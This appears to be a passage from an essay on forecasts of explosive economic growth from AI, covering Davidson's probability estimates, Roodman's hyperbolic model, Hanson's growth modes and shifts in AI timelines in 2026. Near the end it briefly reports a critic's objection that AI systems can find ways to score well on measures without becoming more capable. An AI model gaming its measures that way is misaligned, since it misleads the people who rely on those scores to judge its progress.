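Davidson considers the last three rows unreasonable because they let the past fifty years dominate a forecast for the next eighty. That is fair if nobody knows why growth changed. But someone who thinks higher output stopped leading to more people around 1880 has good reason to discount earlier observations heavily, at least until something restores that link. The method can't give that person a useful date, because the delay could be three decades or nearly two centuries depending on an arbitrary choice of period length.

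Davidson also thinks the variant overcorrects, because one slow period lowers growth permanently. Some return towards the old trend seems more realistic, which would put the median between 2043 and 2082.

A deeper problem is that both models assume whatever drove the acceleration is still working. If growth can speed up again only once AI can replace workers, the curve cannot predict when that will happen. Davidson suggests that someone who expects such AI in thirty years should add those years to the variant's median, which gives about 2110. The starting date then comes entirely from a forecast about AI, and only the pace of acceleration afterwards comes from the historical pattern. Even that pace is doubtful, because the feedback in an economy of AI workers could be much weaker than it was with people, or much stronger in fields such as software.

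### How much does the feedback loop add?

Forecasts that rely on the ideas feedback loop combine the chance that someone develops AI able to replace human labour in time with the chance that growth then becomes explosive. In 2021, Davidson put the first above 30% and the second above one third, which multiply to a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century.

Those were lower bounds. Davidson's best guesses were about 45% and 60%, which multiply to 27%. The possibility of explosive growth without such AI added another percentage point, and the total rounds to 30%. These figures were not at all firm, and Davidson could imagine giving 15% or 60% on a different day.

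The 45% is the chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a very good employee could do remotely. The deadline is 2080 because growth might take two decades to build up. It is a weighted average of three estimates:

- A survey of AI researchers implied about 45%.
- Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when the necessary computing power would be affordable gave a best guess of 70%, which Davidson lowered to 50%.
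- Davidson's own comparison with earlier technological projects gave 15%.

None of these uses the growth of population or output before 1900.

The historical pattern affects the forecast through the second factor. Davidson gave 80% weight to theories in which growth comes from ideas, partly because they explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. He raised the figure to 90% because other theories often predict explosive growth with AI labour too, then lowered it to 80% because existing theories may not apply to an economy without human workers. He also allowed a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, which reduced the estimate to 60% (80% times 75%).

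Suppose, for illustration, that a believer in the historical loop raises that 80% to 95%, while a sceptic cuts it to 50%. The sceptic doesn't go to zero because the modern growth models remain. In this example, the dispute creates a gap of 45 percentage points between their estimates.

| View of the historical loop | Chance of explosive growth, given AI that replaces labour | Overall chance if such AI is 45% likely | Overall chance if it is 90% likely |
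|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 71% | 32% | 64% |
| 2021 best guess | 60% | 27% | 54% |
| Sceptic | 38% | 17% | 34% |

The believer and the sceptic are 15 percentage points apart when the first factor is 45%. Disagreement about AI mattered more in 2021. The three unadjusted estimates of the first factor range from 15% to 70%, and moving from the lowest to the highest raises the overall chance from 9% to 42%.

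The argument about history matters more, though, as AI that replaces labour becomes more likely. If the probability of such AI is 90%, the gap between believer and sceptic doubles to 30 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about how it would affect growth. Direct evidence from economies that use such AI would eventually replace the historical evidence, but little exists yet.

People often object that forecasts of explosive growth amount to saying that this time is different. Davidson partly agrees, because the forecasts assume that AI research will pay off far better than the average research of the past century. But they also assume that output would once again produce more labour, as it did for most of history. For someone who believes in the loop, this precedent makes the forecasts more plausible, though by an amount that is harder to put into numbers. A sceptic about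 the loop can't accept the precedent, and should want stronger evidence from elsewhere.

The demographic explanation of the break makes explosive growth plausible, but it also lowers the growth forecast without AI, because population growth is slowing. It therefore makes growth less likely to continue at its current rate. Davidson gave about a 40% chance that income per person would grow by less than 1.5% a year for the rest of the century, and a 25% chance that it would grow by between 1.5% and 5%.

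### What survives if growth never accelerated smoothly?

Karnofsky considered this question in the Cold Takes note because his essays had cited Roodman's projection that the economy was on track to reach infinite size this century. He accepted that the projection would fail if better data showed no smooth acceleration, and that he would then need a new one. His best guess was that the new one would still show a good chance of explosive growth by 2100.

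The replacement he had in mind was Hanson's sequence of growth modes. The note quotes Hanson's calculation for a slow version of the next mode. If output doubled every two years for twenty doublings, more than in any earlier mode, the mode would end after forty years with output a million times larger. Either the economy would hit physical limits within a few decades or a still faster mode would follow. Karnofsky found this similar in kind to Roodman's projection, though the limits might come somewhat later, perhaps in the twenty-second century.

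He also conceded that growth modes have no strong reason to follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed. This concession matters more than he suggests, because the hyperbola at least has a mechanism behind it that predicts when growth should speed up, whereas the forecast from growth modes relies on two past transitions and a guess that the third will resemble them.

Karnofsky also used history in his essays for two other purposes, which the break undermines less. One was to support the theoretical argument that AI could set off explosive growth. He thought this argument would hold without the history, though the overall case would be somewhat weaker.

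Karnofsky's other purpose was to answer people who demand exceptional evidence for transformative AI because it would break a long run of constant growth. He needs only to show that growth rates have changed greatly before, and a history of jumps shows that just as hyperbolic growth would. This reply seems right, but it does little more than lower the burden of proof, and a forecaster still has to argue that AI will cause the next change.

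### Confidence, ignorance and ruling it out

Davidson describes three attitudes to explosive growth this century: confidence that it will happen, ignorance about whether it will, and confidence that it won't. Most objections to the historical curve, including the break, are reasons to move from confidence that it will happen to ignorance. Confidence that it won't happen would require ruling out sufficiently capable AI, or rejecting every growth model in which such AI makes growth explosive.

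The break should matter most to people who have no theory of growth, since for them 120 years of steady growth at the frontier is evidence that acceleration may be over. People who accept the demographic explanation learn little from those years.

Ignorance alone doesn't give forecasters a probability. "We can't rule it out" is consistent with a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and forecasters have to choose between them mostly based on their beliefs about AI.

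Many economists have been confident that growth won't accelerate sharply. In a 2018 survey that Davidson discusses, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1%. But the survey showed them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention AI. They rated their own expertise at about 6 on a scale where 5 meant having studied the subject without specialising in it and 10 meant being a leading expert.

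Some statistical forecasts look even more certain. They model growth as a constant plus fluctuations that average out to zero, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. Such a model cannot represent a lasting acceleration, so fitting it to data from a perfect hyperbola would still give a constant long-run rate. These forecasts depend on history as much as the hyperbola does, but they extend a shorter period of it. Their narrow ranges leave out the possibility that whatever kept growth steady will change.

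### Growth forecasts that start from modern economies

Models in which machines replace workers usually start with an economy like today's, where growth is steady because the number of workers limits output, so they already include the break. They predict faster growth because of assumptions about AI, and would predict the same if growth in farming societies had never accelerated.

Potlogea and Ho give an example from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI. With its default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI does roughly 50–70% of them. They were surprised that growth rose so much well before full automation.

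Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview, describes an approach that uses even less theory. It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce its own factories and equipment if labour were free. The resulting estimate is that the economy could double roughly every year, much faster than any growth on record. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that labour, including physical labour, is free.

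The decades since 1960 count against such models only as evidence of bottlenecks, since growth did not rise while computers took over more work.

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two from 2023 that have AI adding 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports much higher forecasts from people in or close to the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles in a year during the 2030s.

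Some of this gap would remain even if everyone agreed about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. Outperforming people at many tasks is a weaker condition than replacing them at nearly all, so the survey does not contradict the growth models. But it suggests that economists would give a much lower second factor than Davidson did, and that they expect growth to stay within the range of recent US history even with AI.

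### What were forecasters arguing from in November 2026?

The forecasts that attracted the most attention in late 2026 were about AI itself. Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had moved one member's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The group made the change partly because of results from newer models and a new version of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete.

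According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), many forecasters revised their dates again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Paul Christiano, one of the most prominent, had defended the smooth historical curve against Garfinkel in 2020. He now predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause.

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he too had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

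Patel's argument starts from progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. He expects similarly rapid progress in AI research because computers can check many of its results too, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He also cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

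One critic objected that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the difficulty, since AI systems can find ways to score well without becoming more capable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that general improvements show up on many measures at once, including how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. This disagreement does not depend on whether the world's population grew hyperbolically before 1960.

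Ege Erdil, co-author of *Explosive growth from AI automation* and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more cautious. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) reports that his median date for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

Erdil says they differed mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself through better software alone, without more computing power. He thought there was too little evidence to be confident that this feedback would go far before fading. That depends on how quickly returns diminish in one modern field, which we can't learn from the long record of population and output.

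In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) about three decades away. World growth barely changed between the two interviews, so it can hardly explain why Erdil came to expect AGI sooner.

Erdil's 2040 is close to Roodman's 2043, but the two dates depend on different evidence. Another decade of ordinary growth would push Roodman's date back even if AI advanced as Erdil expected. That decade would give Erdil little reason to change the date for full automation, but it would leave less time for growth to respond before 2043.
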